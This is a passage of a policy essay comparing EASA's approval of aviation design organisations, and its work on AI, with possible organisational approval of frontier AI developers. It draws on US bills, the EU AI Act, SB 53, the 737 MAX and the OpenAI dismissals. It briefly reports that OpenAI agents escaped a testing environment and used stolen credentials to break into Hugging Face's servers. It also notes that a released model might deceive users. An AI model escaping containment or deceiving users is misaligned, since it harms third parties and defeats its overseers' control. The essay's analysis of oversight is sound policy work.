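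CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains crews, was more favourable. Its regulatory staff described the proposal as a set of technology-independent requirements under which a company assesses both ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI before it seeks authorisation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. By his reading, EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035. If that is right, EASA is writing specifications for Level 2 about a decade before their first use.

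### The position in December 2026

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 was due to last three months, but comments did not close until March 2026. When the consultation launched, Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second NPA for 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and Ryan reported that the second NPA was still to come.

The consultation on the proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper closed in August, and EASA still described it as proposed in September. Issue 3's new material on Level 3 may support later rulemaking, but RMT.0742 is based on Issue 2.

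| Text | Latest known status | Effect on a design organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Part 21, Subpart J | Binding | General duties apply to work on AI |
| Basic Regulation as amended by Article 108 and the Omnibus | Binding on the Commission | None until the Commission adopts rules |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Shows what EASA may ask for |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses in September | None yet |
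| Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, comments closed in August | None yet |
| Second NPA | Planned, unpublished in September | Could change organisation rules |

After the second NPA, EASA will have to consult, send the Commission an opinion and wait for an amending regulation. For the changes to equipment approvals in NPA 2025-11, EASA expected about 15 months between the draft and the regulation. At that pace, a second AI proposal published in early 2027 would lead to binding rules in spring 2028, but it may take longer because it affects far more regulations.

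### When an AI tool needs qualification

The duty in the Basic Regulation concerns safety components, so it probably does not apply to an AI tool that engineers use in the office. Such a tool can still affect safety if it helps produce the evidence for a design. Waller's slides list trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside RMT.0742 and Issue 3.

EASA's September 2026 paper to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities recommends a risk-based filter for such tools, suited to each aviation domain. The deciding test is whether somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output before safety-related work relies on it. The paper has no legal force, and EASA told the authorities that it did not expect them to copy one regulatory model unchanged.

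The test resembles established practice for conventional software tools, where whether a tool must be qualified also depends on whether somebody verifies its output. It is easy to apply when an engineer can check the output completely. For example, a design organisation might use a language model to draft a table that matches each certification requirement to a test report. If an engineer compares every row with the requirement and the report, and checks that no requirement is missing, the tool saves typing but the evidence depends on the engineer's work.

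When a tool searches 20,000 service reports for signs of cracking, however, an engineer can read the 40 reports it selects but will not see a relevant report that it missed. Fully verifying the search would mean reading all 20,000, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. If the company uses the search to decide whether a part is safe, it should qualify the tool under EASA's test, for example by measuring how many known cases the tool finds in a sample that experts have already read.

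The paper does not define "fully and independently". A compliance verification engineer under Subpart J may check a document without repeating all the work behind it. The engineer's signature might not amount to full verification of an AI tool's output, especially if the engineer trusts the tool. Companies already need to know what the phrase requires. For example, Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was one of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference that month.

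## Could AI developers be approved in the same way?

EASA has not proposed approving the companies that develop general-purpose AI, and its powers do not extend beyond aviation. AI developer approval is therefore hypothetical. A regulator would approve the organisation that develops AI models, not just its individual models. American legislators have proposed parts of such a scheme.

### What a developer would need

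Most elements of a DOA have a plausible counterpart at a company that trains large models:

| Part of a DOA | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Handbook | Procedures for data, training, testing, security, internal use and release, binding once the regulator accepts them |
| Head of the design organisation | A named executive who answers for the procedures and signs a declaration before a major release |
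| Compliance verification engineer | A qualified person who checks each safety evaluation and did not produce it |
| Independent system monitoring | Auditors from outside the training and product teams, who check whether the procedures work and whether staff follow them |
| Occurrence reporting | A system for collecting reports from staff, users and researchers, with a duty to pass on serious ones |
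| Terms of approval | A list of the activities the company may carry out |
| Privilege of approving minor changes | Freedom to release small model updates without review |

A DOA's terms of approval list products, such as large aeroplanes. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, so a regulator could list activities instead: training above a certain scale, running autonomous agents on the company's own network, offering a model to the public, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Publishing weights probably needs separate permission, because the developer cannot recall them.

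The approval would also have to cover work before release. Aviation already controls this stage by requiring a permit to fly for uncertified prototypes. AI models can also cause damage during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

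The privilege for minor changes would be the hardest part to copy. Some changes look easy to classify, such as correcting a formatting fault (minor) or letting an agent work unattended for days (major). But a change isn't necessarily minor just because the model isn't retrained, since new tools or more computing time for each answer can make the model more capable. After retraining a model, a developer would often have to test it thoroughly before classifying the update as minor, as with the runway-detection network.

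### From licences to entity-based regulation

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for the most capable general-purpose models. They thought these were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulation seems inadequate, and might be excessive for the systems of 2023. They distinguished a licence to deploy a new model widely from a licence to develop one, and saw a case for development licences because someone could steal or leak a model before release. A deployment licence resembles a type certificate more than a DOA, because the developer needs one for each model.

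A plan by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley came closer to organisational approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval schemes for AI, quotes the plan, which would have made licences conditional on the developer's programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The regulator would have been able to audit applicants. OpenAI publicly supported licensing at the time, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government later became more worried about overregulation.

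In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their example of a threshold is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They reject the usual threshold, the amount of computing used to train a model, as a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, for example, outperformed many larger ones at coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside a Californian bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. They also point to risks that examining a model would not reveal, such as a stolen algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or a company quietly abolishing an internal safeguard.

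This is a strong argument for examining organisations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose approving them. They deliberately leave open what covered companies should have to do. They mention possibilities ranging from disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants.

### The proposals of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

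The FRONTIER Act nevertheless has the most to do with organisations. The July version, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, would require the largest developers to retain an "independent verification organisation" to continually assess their governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The government would license the verifiers, but developers would not need a licence. Rep. Trahan has since revised the bill.

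*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Frontier developers would have to join. The body's staff would audit their practices from data selection to monitoring after release, and models would have to pass safety evaluations even for internal use. Safety officers who sign off evaluations could need a licence from the body. Their role would resemble that of a compliance verification engineer, except that they would hold a credential their employer could not take away. A draft executive order for such a body circulated inside the Trump administration, but it had lost momentum, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

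The US government has been influencing AI releases without a licensing law. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 launch with a limited preview at the government's request and received clearance for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress treats this as government approval in practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from ARI, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. By contrast, an applicant for a type certificate knows which requirements it has to meet.

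A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, deals more directly with company organisation. The accord, agreed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls and independent audits. By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord has no penalties for missing these dates, and no company has to wait for an auditor's approval before it trains or releases a model.

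### What existing law requires

Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system that covers much of what a DOA handbook would: design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, so Article 17 applies to its developer only if the developer also provides a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

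*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. Under one of them, set out in Annex VI, the provider assesses itself, so nobody has to approve the organisation before it acts. Most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk follow this route.

Under Annex VII of the Act, a "notified body", an outside organisation designated by a member state, assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It must approve them before the system goes on the market, and it audits the provider afterwards. Of the laws compared here, this procedure comes closest to a DOA. However, it applies only to certain biometric systems, mainly when the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. It also doesn't give the provider privileges like those of a DOA holder.

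The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, assign responsibility for risks within the company, report serious incidents and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The AI Office can ask questions and enforce the underlying law, but developers do not need their organisation approved before they train or release a model.

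California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also works through disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law provides for reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. Large developers must also follow their published frameworks and face civil penalties for violations, but they do not need the state's approval first. A developer with a weak framework could therefore comply as long as it followed it, whereas EASA can refuse a handbook it finds inadequate.

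### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft under a system in which Boeing employees did much of the checking.

Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit within a company to act on the FAA's behalf. When an engineer in the unit finds that a design complies with a requirement, the finding counts as the FAA's own. The engineer therefore represents the government while being paid by the company. Under a DOA, by contrast, staff act only for the company, which is responsible for any change they approve under a privilege.

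The legal difference is clearer than the practical one, because EASA also relies heavily on checks by company employees. Europe's separate review didn't prevent the 737 MAX accidents either, as EASA had accepted the FAA's certification of the aircraft in 2017.

In September 2020, the US House transportation committee published findings that described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure. A 2019 international review led by a former head of the US accident investigation board had also found signs of such pressure. The committee found that Boeing had withheld a simulator result in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety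 assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look like a small change. According to the committee, employees noted in 2013 that presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. An AI developer that could release minor updates without review would have a similar incentive to describe an update as minor.

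Congress reformed the system in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve individual members of company units, penalising supervisors who interfere with them, and obliging manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also restricted the delegation of work on novel, critical features and told the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems. These measures addressed the right weaknesses but did not remove them all. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit was better protected, but that managers could still retaliate against its members through pay and furlough rankings.

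### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how independent a developer's internal safety staff can be. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

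The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Chan reports both accounts, and the published facts are not enough to determine which is right.

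A developer has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, some of which could help an attacker, and an outside investigator has a legitimate need for candid answers from staff. Under an AI developer approval, the handbook could specify in advance what safety staff may give an investigator, who decides in doubtful cases and how quickly. An employee could then answer the investigator's questions without breaking the confidentiality rules.

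To be independent, people with a checking role would also need some protection from the managers whose work they examine. A board committee could review any decision to dismiss or demote them, and the company could be required to report it to the regulator. EASA's power to approve significant changes to a design organisation is a partial precedent. A regulator with access to the records could investigate a disputed dismissal without making the company's secrets public.

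A DOA would not supply all of this, since its verification engineers are independent only of the author of the document they check. Whistleblower laws also leave a gap, because SB 53 protects reports to certain authorities and to responsible people within the company, but not reports to METR. An AI scheme would therefore need stronger protection than the aviation model offers, closer to the American reforms after the 737 MAX crashes.

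### Objections and replies

General-purpose models have no agreed certification basis. Aviation specifications set the loads a seat must withstand, but no comparable document specifies how reliably a model must refuse to help with a cyberattack. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework on similar grounds, because it depends on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that still have to be built. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulation of companies should help society find the answers, so it cannot wait for them. A regulator can already judge whether a developer records its tests, investigates failures and reports bad results. This reply justifies investigation and audits, but it does not justify giving developers much freedom to approve their own changes, because a company cannot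 credibly certify that an update meets a standard that has not been written.

Regulators also lack expertise. The Cato Institute considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. Salaries are part of the problem, as Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Thomas's industry-funded body could pay that, and the FRONTIER Act would use private assessors. Examining a handful of organisations may also take fewer experts than examining every model. But the 737 MAX shows the danger of substituting company checks for expertise at the regulator. The FAA needed experts who could recognise that a seemingly modest function deserved attention, and an AI regulator would need similar experts.

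Approval could favour large firms, which can afford compliance departments and benefit from rules that keep competitors out. The usual response is to exempt small developers, as Part 21 does for designers of some light aircraft. A threshold of $1 billion in annual spending would exempt almost every start-up. The FRONTIER Act would apply continuous outside assessment only to companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Exempting smaller companies addresses the concern about competition but could reduce safety, because those companies may eventually build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier.

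Good procedures do not prove that a product is safe. A developer could follow its handbook exactly and still release a model that deceives its users, because its tests failed to reveal the behaviour. For the same reason, EASA certifies aircraft designs as well as approving the organisations that produce them. This rules out using organisational approval in place of examining models. It is a weaker objection to using both, for example by adding organisational approval to the MONITOR Act's release licences. Model testing alone would not show that a company guards its algorithms badly or has disbanded its internal auditors.

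Finally, models change much faster than aircraft. A leading developer may release several models in the time EASA takes to investigate a new design organisation. Supporters of organisational regulation can reply that companies change more slowly than their products, so an approval could outlast many models. That is true of a company's identity and spending, but perhaps not of its safety organisation, which managers can restructure in weeks. Audits every two years would miss too much. The continuous access planned in the FRONTIER Act, combined with a duty to report major changes before they take effect, fits the industry better. A regulator would still have to decide within days whether a new training method falls within the existing approval, and EASA's procedures provide little precedent for deciding that quickly.
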